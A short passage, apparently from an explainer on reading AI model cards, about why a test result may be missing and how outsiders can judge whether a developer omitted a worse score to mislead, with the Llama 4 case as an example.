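A test may also be missing because nobody ran it. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it may skip expensive studies with human participants for models that aren't its most capable, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

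Showing that a developer left out a result to mislead readers requires evidence that it ran the test, knew the result was worse than the ones it published, and had no other good reason to omit it. Outsiders can rarely establish the first two from a card. They could find out more in the Llama 4 case than in most because they could test the released model, and the private variants had left traces on a public site. In an ordinary case, a reader can ask the developer for the missing score, look for it in a rival's table or an outside evaluation, and treat any claim that depends on it as unproven until it is found.
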